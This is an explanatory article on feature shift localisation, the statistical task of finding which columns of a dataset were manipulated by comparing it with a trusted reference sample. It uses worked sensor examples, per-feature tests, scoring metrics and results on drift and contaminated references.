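# Finding which features of a dataset were manipulated by comparing it with a trusted sample

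## What it means to find a manipulated feature

Feature shift localisation means finding which columns of a dataset someone or something has altered by comparing the dataset with a trusted one. It is a problem in statistics and machine learning, and people face it when they run sensor networks, merge hospital records or clean genetic databases. A greenhouse with three sensors illustrates the task.

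### A small example

The readings below are invented. Two thermometers, one at the north end and one at the south, and a hygrometer each took six readings at scattered times on a Monday, when the owner trusted all three instruments. Somebody then set the south thermometer to report five degrees less than the true temperature, and each instrument took six more readings on Tuesday.

| Reading | Mon. north (°C) | Mon. south (°C) | Mon. humidity (%) | Tue. north (°C) | Tue. south (°C) | Tue. humidity (%) |
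| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 19 | 71 | 19 | 15 | 69 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 66 | 21 | 17 | 65 |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | 60 | 24 | 20 | 58 |
| 4 | 25 | 26 | 55 | 24 | 20 | 57 |
| 5 | 22 | 23 | 62 | 21 | 17 | 64 |
| 6 | 18 | 19 | 70 | 18 | 14 | 72 |

A *feature* is one column of a dataset. Here each feature is a sensor, but in other datasets it could be a survey answer or a pixel position. Monday's rows are the *reference sample*, which the owner trusts to be unaltered. Tuesday's rows are the *query sample*, which has the same features but may have been altered. The south thermometer is a *manipulated feature* because an attacker or a fault has changed its values in the query sample.

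A *summary* is a number or short list of numbers computed from a sample. The mean is the most familiar. Monday's means are 21.0, 22.0 and 64.0, and Tuesday's are 21.2, 17.2 and 64.2. Variances and histograms are also summaries, and so is a *learned embedding*, whose formula comes from training a neural network rather than from a person's choice.

A feature's *marginal distribution* is the spread of its values, ignoring the other two columns. The south thermometer's readings run from 19 to 26 on Monday and from 14 to 20 on Tuesday. The *joint distribution* describes which values occur together. In every row, the south thermometer reads one degree above the north one on Monday and four degrees below it on Tuesday. A *conditional distribution* is the spread of one feature given the values of others. When the north thermometer reads 18, the south one reads 19 on Monday and 14 on Tuesday.

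A value can be ordinary for its column but odd given the other values in its row. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) uses a table of 297 cars in which the Ssangyong Rodius has an acceleration time of 0 seconds, an obvious error from that column alone. The Fiat 500 Abarth is narrow, but not strikingly so among cars in general, and its width stands out only when considered with its top speed and acceleration.

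The north thermometer's mean also moved between the two days, by 0.2 degrees, although nobody had touched it, because the means of small samples vary by chance. A *two-sample test* is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution, allowing for such variation. One simple version pools the twelve readings in a column, splits them into two groups of six in all 924 possible ways, and counts the splits in which the group means differ by at least as much as the real ones. For the south thermometer, 16 splits (1.7%) meet this condition, so chance is a poor explanation. For the north thermometer and the hygrometer, all 924 meet it, so their differences are consistent with chance.

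### Detection and localisation

*Detection* means deciding whether the query differs from the reference, and *localisation* means naming the features responsible. A single distance between the two datasets is enough for detection but not for localisation. For example, if each day's three means are treated as a point in space, the straight-line distance between Monday and Tuesday is 4.84. It would also be 4.84 if the culprit had lowered the north thermometer's readings by five degrees and left the south one's alone.

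More refined distances also fail to show which columns differ. Maximum mean discrepancy, a popular one, compares the average similarity of rows within each sample with the average similarity of rows across the two. With a suitable measure of similarity, it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, as Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*. This makes it good for detecting a difference, but it combines all the columns into one number. To identify the columns that differ, Mitsuzawa and colleagues have to give each column its own weight, tune the weights until the two samples look as different as possible, and then check which weights are large.

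Localisation is also harder than detection, and what works for detection may not work for localisation. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, simulated a network of 25 sensors, altered three of them, and ran their test over a sliding window of recent readings. In the version where every sensor depended directly on every other, a window of 200 readings led to 87% of alarms being right, but only 29% of the sensors the test then named had been altered. With a window of 800, 66% of alarms were right and 48% of the named sensors had been altered.

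### The formal task

The definition that the rest of the discussion relies on comes from Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*. It starts from two samples, the reference X with N rows and the query Y with M rows. Each row is a list of d numbers, one per feature, so d is 3 in the greenhouse. Behind X lies a distribution p and behind Y a distribution q. These are the full joint distributions, which an observer could know exactly only by collecting readings for ever under unchanged conditions. D is any valid statistical distance, a function that equals zero when two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. C is a set of features, and S is the set of all the features left over. The task is to find the smallest C for which

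D(p_S, q_S) = 0, given that D(p, q) > 0,

where p_S and q_S are the joint distributions of the remaining features alone, after someone has deleted the columns in C. In words: the two samples differ, and C is the smallest set of features whose removal makes the rest equally distributed in both.

In the greenhouse C contains the south thermometer and nothing else. Deleting the north thermometer instead leaves the mismatch in place. Deleting all three columns removes it, but so does deleting one, and this is why the definition asks for the smallest set. (The smallest set is not always unique, which is one reason why Mitsuzawa and colleagues define their own target differently.)

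Any real method has only X and Y, not p and q, so it returns an estimate of C. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the definition that uses a small tolerance instead of zero. Trying every possible C is also infeasible, so practical methods all take shortcuts. Twenty-five features already have more than 33 million subsets, and the largest dataset in both papers' experiments, a collection of dog DNA, has 198,473 features.

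The definition picks out the guilty features only under some assumptions, and the data cannot vouch for them.

The reference must be clean. If Monday's south readings were false and Tuesday's were true, the calculation would return the same C, and the owner would try to repair a working thermometer.

Finding manipulated features requires that some features are untouched and that the query would have matched the reference if nobody had altered it. Suppose that all three greenhouse columns differ on Tuesday. Either a cold front or an intruder with access to every sensor could have caused this. C is now the whole table and S is empty, so no column can show that the two days were comparable. Barrabés and colleagues therefore confine themselves to cases where at most some of the features have shifted. Kulinski and colleagues reach the same limit by considering an adversary who controls the entire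 system, against whom they see no hope of detecting anything from sensor data alone. The 2023 paper by Barrabés and colleagues is stricter and requires the untouched features to outnumber the altered ones, because after certain changes either of two equal-sized groups could equally well be the altered one.

Real data often fail to match a trusted sample even without tampering, because of *natural drift*, a change with an innocent cause such as a new season or a different population. When Kulinski and colleagues ran their basic test on real energy, gas-sensor and Covid-19 records in their original time order, it reported a shift every time, whether or not they had altered the data.

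Kulinski and colleagues also require that no sensor's value causes another's. If the south thermometer controlled the heating, a false low reading would switch the heater on, and the other two instruments would then correctly measure a warmer, drier greenhouse. All three columns would then differ from the trusted sample, even though only one had been tampered with.

### Altered columns and altered rows

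The south thermometer is wrong in all of Tuesday's rows. The intruder could instead have forged every value in a single row, say reading 4, and left the other five rows alone. Statisticians call this second pattern casewise or rowwise contamination, and it requires a different search. Ten forged rows in a thousand will usually shift the distribution of every feature slightly, so the correct answer to the formal task would be most or all of the columns. That answer doesn't help the owner, who needs a list of the ten rows. Mitsuzawa and colleagues treat finding the places where two samples differ most as a separate problem from finding the variables that differ.

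Methods built for bad rows do no better on a bad column. They discard suspect rows or give them less weight, and they need at least half of the rows to be entirely clean, as Hubert and colleagues point out. A column that is wrong throughout leaves no clean rows. Even scattered errors can leave fewer than half the rows clean. If each entry in a table with d columns independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected share of rows with at least one wrong entry is 1 − 0.95^d, which is 51% for 14 columns and 97% for 70.

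Column-wise methods have the advantage of drawing on many altered rows at once. Any one of Tuesday's south readings is a believable temperature for a greenhouse. Kulinski and colleagues test whole batches because a careful attacker's readings can each pass as normal even when a run of them does not. In their attack model, a compromised sensor therefore stays compromised from the first false reading onwards. Such methods have much less evidence to work with when someone falsifies a column in only a handful of rows.

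### Scoring an answer

To find out how well a method localises, researchers alter some columns themselves, so that they know the true C, and compare it with the set that the method returns. Suppose that they alter 4 features out of 25 and the method flags 5, of which 3 are right. *Precision* is the share of flagged features that were manipulated, here 3/5 or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of manipulated features that the method flagged, here 3/4 or 0.75. The *F-1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

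F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a method cannot get a good score just by flagging many features. A method that flagged all 25 features would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.16 and an F-1 score of 0.28. The ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.58.

Both papers by Barrabés and colleagues report F-1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, but an operator may much prefer a wasted inspection to a compromised sensor that stays in service, or the reverse. The reference and the query in these experiments are usually random halves of one dataset, with 5%, 10% or 25% of the features altered in one half, so the two would match if nothing had been altered. The scores measure how well a method does under that condition, and someone comparing this year's data with last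 year's should expect lower scores.

### From faulty sensors to genomes

Engineers looked for broken sensors in this way before anyone presented it as a defence against attack. *Proximity-Based Anomaly Detection using Sparse Structure Learning* (Idé, Lozano and colleagues, 2009) scores each variable by how much its dependence on the others changed between reference data and test data. *A Consistent Method for Graph Based Anomaly Localization* (2015) gives an algorithm for finding faulty sensors with a consistency guarantee, roughly a proof that the answer becomes correct as data accumulate. *Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem* (Hara, Katsuki and colleagues, 2017) formalises nearly the same task as the one above, without assuming any particular shape for the distributions. Kulinski and colleagues (2020) added an adversary. Their leading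 example is a military sensor network in which an opponent has taken over some of the sensors, and the defender has to know which ones to inspect or reset. Barrabés and colleagues applied the problem to data cleaning in medicine and genomics, where hospitals record patients' characteristics differently and laboratories read DNA with different equipment. If such sources are merged carelessly, some columns will disagree for reasons unrelated to the patients.

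The same methods can serve all these users because they take only the values in the two samples as input. A south thermometer that reads five degrees low produces the same table whether its calibration slipped, a technician botched a conversion or an intruder reset it. The same holds for *data poisoning*, the altering of training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Kulinski and colleagues consider it difficult, and in certain cases perhaps impossible, to tell a hostile shift from a benign one without further assumptions. If a method flags the south thermometer, the owner still has to inspect it to learn the cause.

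## Choosing the reference sample

A good reference sample looks the way the query would have looked if nobody had altered it. If the two samples differ for any other reason, the comparison will flag unaltered features, and the owner will waste time inspecting instruments that work.

### What makes a reference fit for use

The owner should know who or what recorded the reference and who has been able to change it since. Checking that the values look tidy is not enough. If the south thermometer had slipped a week before Monday, both days would contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

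The reference rows should come from the same population as the query and from a comparable period. For a greenhouse in June, readings from the previous June may be a better reference than readings from March. Both samples also need the same processing, including the same units, rounding and handling of missing values. If one hospital records a missing blood pressure as 0 and another leaves the field blank, the column's mean will differ between them even if nobody has tampered with it.

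How many rows are enough depends on how small a change matters. If a feature has standard deviation s in both samples, the difference between its two means varies by chance with a standard deviation of

s × √(1/N + 1/M),

where N and M are the numbers of rows in the reference and the query. The thermometers' readings on Monday have a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, so with six readings a day the chance variation is about 1.6 degrees. A five-degree fault stands out against that and a one-degree fault doesn't. Six hundred readings on each day would cut the chance variation to 0.16 degrees, but 600 on Monday and six on Tuesday would only cut it to 1.2, because the smaller sample dominates the sum.

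The formula assumes that the rows are independent. For one experiment, Kulinski and colleagues interpolated daily Covid-19 death counts into about 10,000 half-hourly rows. Neighbouring rows in such a table are nearly identical, so the table holds far less information than 10,000 independent observations would.

Two samples matched on the obvious characteristics may still differ. Springer and Laio (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution*, compared groups of electrocardiograms from people classed as healthy. Each recording had 782 features, such as wave heights and the intervals between waves. The two groups in each comparison were matched by age and sex but had different mixtures of three recording devices.

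For each recording, Springer and Laio found the nearest neighbours in the two groups combined and counted how many belonged to the recording's own group. If the groups were alike, the count would behave like a series of coin tosses. They removed the recordings with the most lopsided counts until such counts were no more common than expected by chance, then searched for the features that best distinguished the removed recordings from the rest.

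In four comparisons, roughly 3–6% of each group was removed, and the removed recordings came disproportionately from devices that were unevenly represented between the groups. Between 120 and 140 of the 782 features distinguished these recordings. The lists of features also varied with the contrast between devices. Two comparisons with nearly the same contrast gave lists with an overlap of 0.86 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one), whereas the list from a comparison with a different contrast overlapped with the others by only about 0.25.

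Anyone who had used one of these groups as the reference for the other would have found more than a hundred suspect features, though none had been tampered with. The devices may not be the only cause, since Springer and Laio could not rule out differences in body build, electrode placement or recording site. Even after the odd recordings are removed, the remaining ones may still differ in ways too small for the method to detect. When Springer and Laio trained diagnostic classifiers on one group and tested them on the other, removing the odd recordings improved the results for one heart condition and worsened them for another.

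### Scaling the two samples

Features come in different units, and many methods need them on a common scale. One usual formula is

x′ = (x − a) / (b − a),

where a and b are the feature's smallest and largest values. Another subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In both cases the analyst should compute the constants from the reference alone and apply them unchanged to both samples. The greenhouse thermometers show why.

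| Feature | Monday, scaled | Tuesday, with Monday's constants | Tuesday, with its own constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North thermometer | 0 to 1, mean 0.43 | 0 to 0.86, mean 0.45 | 0 to 1, mean 0.53 |
| South thermometer | 0 to 1, mean 0.43 | −0.71 to 0.14, mean −0.26 | 0 to 1, mean 0.53 |

With Monday's constants, the south thermometer is plainly wrong. With Tuesday's own constants, its column is identical to the north thermometer's in every row, as it is on Monday, so the five-degree fault no longer shows in the mean, the histogram, or the relation between the two thermometers.

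This happens with any shift or stretch. If an attacker replaces every x by cx + k, with c positive, the smallest and largest values become ca + k and cb + k. Scaling the altered column by itself then gives

(cx + k − ca − k) / (cb + k − ca − k) = (x − a) / (b − a),

which is what the untouched column would have given. A thermometer that somebody had switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit (c = 1.8, k = 32) would pass unnoticed. Standardising each sample by its own mean and standard deviation has the same flaw.

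A compromise is to compute the constants from the two samples pooled. Both samples then go through the same formula, so a shift between them doesn't cancel out, but the query can influence the scale. One forged reading of 10,000 degrees would compress all the genuine readings into a narrow range near zero. An outlier in the reference can have the same effect, so it's worth checking the reference's extremes before using them as constants.

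Values below 0 or above 1 in the scaled query are evidence of manipulation, so the analyst should not clip them. A histogram needs an open-ended bin on each side to count them.

Barrabés and colleagues scaled each of their benchmark datasets before splitting it and altering one half, so the alteration could not affect the scaling constants. Their scores therefore don't cover files that were scaled separately before being received. Someone with such files needs the raw values, or at least the constants each supplier used.

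### Comparing the reference with itself

Before looking at the query, the owner can split the reference at random into two halves and compare them with the method and thresholds intended for the real comparison. Both halves are trusted, so every flag is a false alarm. Repeating this with many splits gives the average number of false alarms. If 4 of 200 features typically exceed the threshold, the owner can expect about 4 false alarms in the real comparison too, and 5 flags would not be a reason to suspect manipulation.

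The number of false alarms can be large when there are many features. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate per feature would flag about 39 of the 782 electrocardiogram features even if nothing had changed. The halves also have fewer rows than the full reference, so their means vary more, and a fixed limit such as "one degree apart" will produce more false alarms in the control run than in a comparison of larger samples. It is therefore best to make the halves as large as the samples in the real comparison.

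Monday's six greenhouse readings are too few for this. Six readings can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of these, the observed split and the same split with the groups swapped, always count as at least as extreme as the observed one. The test described earlier therefore can't give a p-value below 2 in 20, or 10%, so a control run at the usual 5% level would flag nothing, whatever the readings were.

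A control run without flags also doesn't show how sensitive the method is. Springer and Laio tested their method on artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 background rows in each sample. When the two samples had the same distribution, the method flagged no features in any of 11 runs. It also flagged none when they shifted part of one sample by 0.05 in three features. At a shift of 0.1, it began to flag the right three features, along with some wrong ones, and the results became stable from 0.2. The owner can run a similar check by altering a few columns in one half of the reference and seeing whether the method finds them.

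A random split of the reference sample puts early and late rows in both halves, so it measures only sampling variation. Splitting the sample by date shows how much the data change over time, and for many real datasets that change is much larger.

### Natural drift

Drift caused the basic test of Kulinski and colleagues to always report a shift in the energy, gas-sensor and Covid-19 records. In half of the trials, they shuffled one feature's values among the query rows. This kept the feature's overall set of values the same but disrupted its relationship with the other features, which is the kind of change their test checks for.

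They first set the alarm threshold with an ordinary *bootstrap*, which estimates chance variation by drawing new samples from the data.

1. Pool the rows of the reference and the query.
2. Draw two new samples at random from the pool, each as large as the original.
3. Compute the test's measure of difference for every feature.
4. Repeat many times, and set the threshold at a level that the measure rarely exceeds.

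Each random draw mixes rows from the whole period, so the two new samples never differ by date, while the real reference and query do. The difference between the real samples therefore always exceeded the threshold, and the test flagged every trial. Since half of the trials contained an attack, the test had 100% recall and 50% precision on all three datasets.

Kulinski and colleagues then devised a bootstrap that allows for time.

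1. Set aside a stretch of the record that is known to be clean. They used half of the data.
2. Pick a random moment in that stretch. Treat the block of rows just before it as a reference and the block just after it as a query, with each block as long as the samples in the real comparison.
3. Compute the measure of difference between the two blocks.
4. Repeat with other moments, 500 times in their experiments, and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the results exceed.

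These blocks differ by date just as the real samples do, so the threshold allows for ordinary drift. The table gives the precision and recall for detecting an attack. For the "shuffled" rows, Kulinski and colleagues first shuffled the order of the whole dataset, which removed the drift but kept the relations between features.

| Data | Time order | Ordinary bootstrap, precision / recall (%) | Time-aware bootstrap, precision / recall (%) |
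| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | kept | 50.00 / 100 | 16.67 / 8.86 |
| Energy | shuffled | 74.57 / 97.74 | 75.25 / 96.20 |
| Gas sensors | kept | 50.00 / 100 | 11.11 / 2.27 |
| Gas sensors | shuffled | 97.30 / 100 | 75.86 / 100 |
| Covid-19 | kept | 50.00 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Covid-19 | shuffled | 66.67 / 88.61 | 75.00 / 82.76 |

The time-aware bootstrap found 8.86% of the attacks on the energy data when the data was kept in time order, and 96.20% when it was shuffled. Kulinski and colleagues explain that the threshold had risen so far that the attacks were hidden among the natural shifts. Similarly, if a greenhouse's average temperature often moves by three degrees from one week to the next, a threshold high enough to allow for those changes would not flag a thermometer that reads two degrees low.

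A high threshold explains the missed attacks but not the low precision. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered trials, a precision of 16.67% and a recall of 8.86% imply that the test also flagged about 44% of the unaltered energy trials. A threshold based on past drift is reliable only if later drift is similar, and here the data used to set the threshold had probably drifted less than some of the later data.

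Better modelling helped only a little. Kulinski and colleagues had already replaced each reading with its change since the previous one, which removes slow trends. When they also used a more flexible neural model of the joint distribution, recall on the energy data rose to 62.62%, but precision was only 55%, and the test identified the right feature in under 4% of the attacks. They suggested that models that predict each reading from earlier ones might help, but did not try them.

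The shuffled results represent the case where the reference and query cover the same period. An owner can sometimes arrange this, for example by keeping a few trusted instruments running beside the others. Otherwise, it makes sense to use a reference from the same season, compare parts of it from different dates to measure the usual drift, and accept that faults smaller than that drift will go unnoticed.

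### If the reference is contaminated

Suppose the south thermometer had already been reading five degrees low for a fraction c of Monday. Monday's mean would then be 5c degrees too low, and the expected gap between the two days would shrink from 5 degrees to 5(1 − c). If half of Monday's readings were bad, the expected gap would be 2.5 degrees.

Evidence on how much this matters comes mainly from the related problem of finding bad rows. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied a method that gives each row a score for strangeness and ranks a new row against n reference rows. The new row's p-value is

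p = (1 + number of reference rows that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and a small p marks it as an outlier. Take 99 genuine reference rows and a fraudulent transaction that scores above all of them. Its p-value is 1/100, and a test at the 5% level catches it. If five of the 99 rows are themselves frauds with still higher scores, p rises to 6/100 and the transaction passes.

Bashari and colleagues proved that this ordinary kind of contamination makes the test too cautious, and confirmed it on nine datasets. The test raises fewer false alarms than intended and misses more outliers. An adversary could instead cause too many false alarms by planting rows with unusually low scores in the reference sample, which would make genuine new rows look strange by comparison.

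Bashari and colleagues found that deleting the strangest rows from the reference can push false alarms well above the intended rate, because some of those rows are genuine and the reference has too narrow a spread without them. They get better results by having a person check a limited number of the strangest rows, perhaps 50, and deleting only the bad ones. Keeping just a small, fully checked reference is less attractive, because p can never fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference rows.

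This remedy depends on people recognising bad rows, and often they can't. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the images in sets of 1,000 small labelled photographs, then gave the sets to 48 professional data labellers. The labellers caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack had only changed labels, such as labelling a cat "dog", but missed more than 86% when it had only made small changes to the pixels. They also rejected 9% of the clean images, so their verdicts on altered pixels were not much better than guesses.

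Existing algorithms were unreliable too. Zeng and colleagues tested five, and many of the results were worse than picking images at random. In one attack that poisoned 10% of a class, an algorithm that chose the images closest to a reconstructed typical example chose only poisoned ones.

When one image in a trusted set of 100 was poisoned, the share of poisoned images that a leading detector caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. Histograms of single features should be affected less, because one bad row in 100 can change the height of a bar by at most one percentage point. But a single huge value can shift a mean by any amount.

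Zeng and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called Meta-Sift. A model trained on clean images makes large errors on poisoned ones, so the algorithm looks for a division of the data such that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It weights each image by how well it fits the training part. It repeats this with several models and slightly distorted copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class. In all twelve attack settings on one standard dataset, the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison. Two attempts by attackers who knew the algorithm and had all the data also failed to get a poisoned image into the selection.

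The selection must be limited to about 5% of the data to stay clean under every kind of attack tested, and the poisoned images must be a minority. Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm only on image classification, and they suspect that it favours unusually consistent images. Its selection may therefore be a poor reference for comparing columns. A reference with too little variety would make ordinary variation in the query look like manipulation, as happened when Bashari and colleagues deleted the strangest rows.

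None of these ways of picking clean rows helps when a column is wrong in every row. The owner then needs evidence from outside the table, such as readings from a second instrument or a record of where the data came from.

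## Comparing means, variances and histograms one feature at a time

The simplest way to look for manipulated features is to compare the dataset with the trusted sample one column at a time. The analyst computes the same summary of the column in both samples, divides the difference by the amount chance usually produces, and flags the column if the result is large. This is quick even with many thousands of columns, and data-monitoring tools do it routinely. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested columns this way only to decide whether two datasets differed, but the individual results also show which columns differ.

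Suppose a factory has 100 sensors, and the reference and the query each contain 1,000 readings from every sensor. When nobody interferes, each sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. No reading depends on earlier ones or on the other sensors.

### Means

The usual comparison of means is

z = (mean in query − mean in reference) / √(s_X²/N + s_Y²/M),

where s_X² and s_Y² are the feature's variances in the reference and the query. The denominator, known as the *standard error*, measures chance variation as before but lets the two variances differ. In the factory it is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or 0.045.

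With one sensor, the owner could flag it when z was above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. With 100 sensors, the owner needs a threshold of 3.48 standard errors to keep the chance of any false flag near 5%. A sensor's mean then has to move by 3.48 × 0.045, or about 0.16 standard deviations, to be flagged. For a greenhouse thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, that is a little over 0.4 degrees.

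The test flags a true shift of 0.16 only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. For a true shift of size δ, the probability of a flag is approximately

Φ(δ / standard error − 3.48),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an 80% chance of a flag, the shift has to be 0.19. To have the same chance of catching a shift of 0.1, the owner would need about 3,700 rows in each sample.

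Comparing means will not detect a change that leaves the mean the same, however many rows there are. Barrabés and colleagues scaled every feature in their benchmark to run from 0 to 1, and in one of their manipulations they randomly added or subtracted a small amount from each value. The additions and subtractions roughly cancel out in the mean, but they make the values more spread out.

### Variances

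A comparison of variances can pick up that extra spread. For normally distributed data, the test is

z = (s_Y² − s_X²) / (s² × √(2/(N − 1) + 2/(M − 1))),

where s² is the variance that the two samples share if nothing has changed. The factory's standard error is 0.063, so at the same threshold of 3.48 the variance has to rise or fall by about 22%. Some analysts prefer the ratio s_Y²/s_X², which should be close to 1. In large samples the two versions give nearly the same answer.

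Adding or subtracting an amount a at random raises a feature's variance by about a². Barrabés and colleagues used amounts of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, which would raise the variance of a feature with a standard deviation of 0.2 by 1%, 6% and 25%. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the 25% increase would be just large enough to flag. The owner would need about 480,000 rows in each sample to have an even chance of flagging the 1% increase.

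Comparing variances cannot reveal a shift that is the same in every row. If someone sets a thermometer to read five degrees low, the variance of its readings does not change.

Non-normal data also affect this formula more than the one for means, because the standard error of a sample variance depends on *kurtosis*, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential one, which often describes waiting times. For exponential data, the true standard error is twice what the formula gives. A threshold set at 3.48 standard errors is then only 1.74 true standard errors, and about 8% of untouched features will exceed it. The owner can avoid this by setting the threshold from the data, with the permutation method described below.

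### Cumulative distributions

Some manipulations change neither the mean nor the variance. If someone replaced every reading in the factory with −1 or +1, chosen by coin toss, the mean would still be 0 and the variance 1, but the readings would look very different from the originals.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For any value x, let F_X(x) and F_Y(x) be the shares of reference and query rows at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

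D = max over x of |F_X(x) − F_Y(x)|.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes it as one of the most common tests for single variables that do not assume a particular shape of distribution. In the coin-tossing example, about 16% of the original readings lie at or below −1, compared with half of the forged ones, so D is about 0.34. In large samples, the gap that chance exceeds with probability α is close to

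√(ln(2/α)/2) × √(1/N + 1/M).

For 100 sensors with 1,000 rows in each sample, the threshold is 0.091, and the coin-tossing forgery is far beyond it.

This breadth makes the test less sensitive to simple changes. The table compares it with the other two tests in the factory. Each entry is roughly the smallest change that a test flags half the time.

| Test | Same shift in every row | Change in variance only | Rows to move by 5 standard deviations |
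| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.16 standard deviations | never flags it | 3% |
| Variance | never flags it | rise of 22% | 0.9% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | a little over 0.2 standard deviations | about double | about 9% |

When only one column has changed, testing columns individually can still work much better than testing the whole table. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated daily monitoring of census records with 14 features and gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on as many as 90% of the days after the shift began. Maximum mean discrepancy, which combines all the columns into one distance, almost never raised one with its default settings.

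### Categories and histograms

Means and cumulative distributions make no sense for a feature such as blood group, whose values have no order. The analyst can instead compare the share of rows in each category. The same method works for numbers if the analyst first sorts them into bins, although a histogram distance ignores how far apart the bins are.

A popular distance in industry is the Population Stability Index, or PSI. If p_j and q_j are the shares of category j in the reference and the query,

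PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j).

By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as significant change. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance produces depends on the number of rows and categories. Building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba recommends multiplying the PSI by NM/(N + M), where N and M are the numbers of rows in the two samples. If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of categories, so the analyst can read the threshold from a standard table.

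Suppose that a survey question has four possible answers, with these shares among 1,000 trusted and 1,000 suspect responses.

| Answer | Reference | Query | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| D | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The PSI is 0.040, which by convention counts as little change. But multiplying it by 1000 × 1000 / 2000 gives 20.0, which exceeds the chi-square threshold of 17.7 for one of 100 features, so the survey question deserves a flag. The last column shows that most of the difference comes from answer D.

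With few rows, the fixed cut-offs fail in the opposite direction, raising alarms when nothing has changed. Singh drew daily batches at random from the reference itself and raised an alarm when PSI exceeded 0.2. There were alarms on all 30 days with 50 rows a day, on 29 days with 100 rows, on about 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Singh sorted the values into 10 bins, for which the chi-square formula gives an average PSI of 0.18 when 50 unaltered rows are compared with a very large reference.

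The multiplier has to allow for chance variation in both samples. Ba warns that some analysts might treat the reference as exact and multiply by M alone. With five categories and two samples of equal size, this would raise the test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31%.

PSI also breaks down when a category is empty in one sample, since the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Ba recommends the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* in such cases:

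JS = ½ Σ [p_j ln(2p_j / (p_j + q_j)) + q_j ln(2q_j / (p_j + q_j))].

In the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a category that is empty in one sample contributes zero to that sample's half of the sum. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. When the two samples are similar, eight times the divergence is close to the PSI. For the survey question, eight times the divergence is 0.039 and the PSI is 0.040, so the same chi-square threshold applies.

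### When only some of the rows change

An attacker or an intermittent fault may alter a column in only a fraction of the query's rows. Suppose that somebody moves a share π of a sensor's readings by δ standard deviations, starting from a variance of 1. The effects are:

- the mean moves by πδ
- the variance rises by π(1 − π)δ²
- the gap between the cumulative distributions is at most π.

If both samples have n rows, the mean changes by πδ√(n/2) standard errors and the variance by π(1 − π)δ²√n/2 standard errors.

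For example, moving 10 of the 1,000 readings by 5 standard deviations shifts the mean by 0.05, or 1.1 standard errors. The test of means would flag a shift of this size about 1% of the time. The variance rises by 0.25, or 3.9 standard errors, so the test of variances would flag it about two times in three. The cumulative distributions differ by no more than 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.091. If the attacker moved five readings up and five down, the mean would not change, but the variance would still rise by about 0.25.

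The table applies the formulas to other combinations. The threshold is again 3.48.

| Share of rows moved | Size of move (standard deviations) | Change in mean (standard errors) | Change in variance (standard errors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.4 | 6.3 |

The variance is more sensitive than the mean when δ is greater than √2/(1 − π), or about 1.4 standard deviations when the share of altered rows is small. It gives extra weight to distant values because it squares their distance from the mean. Small shifts in a small share of rows are hard to detect with either statistic. If the attacker shifts a tenth as many rows by the same amount, the mean moves a tenth as far, and the owner needs a hundred times as many rows to detect the change.

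A bin reserved for extreme values also helps. Suppose the owner decides in advance to count readings more than 4 standard deviations above the reference mean. If the samples are the same size and nobody has tampered with them, each such reading is equally likely to be in either sample, so the chance that all k of them are in the same one is 2 × 0.5^k. With 100 sensors, 12 such readings in the query and none in the reference would be enough for a flag. In the example above, only about eight of the ten altered readings would be that high, so the bin would narrowly miss the manipulation, which the variance usually detects.

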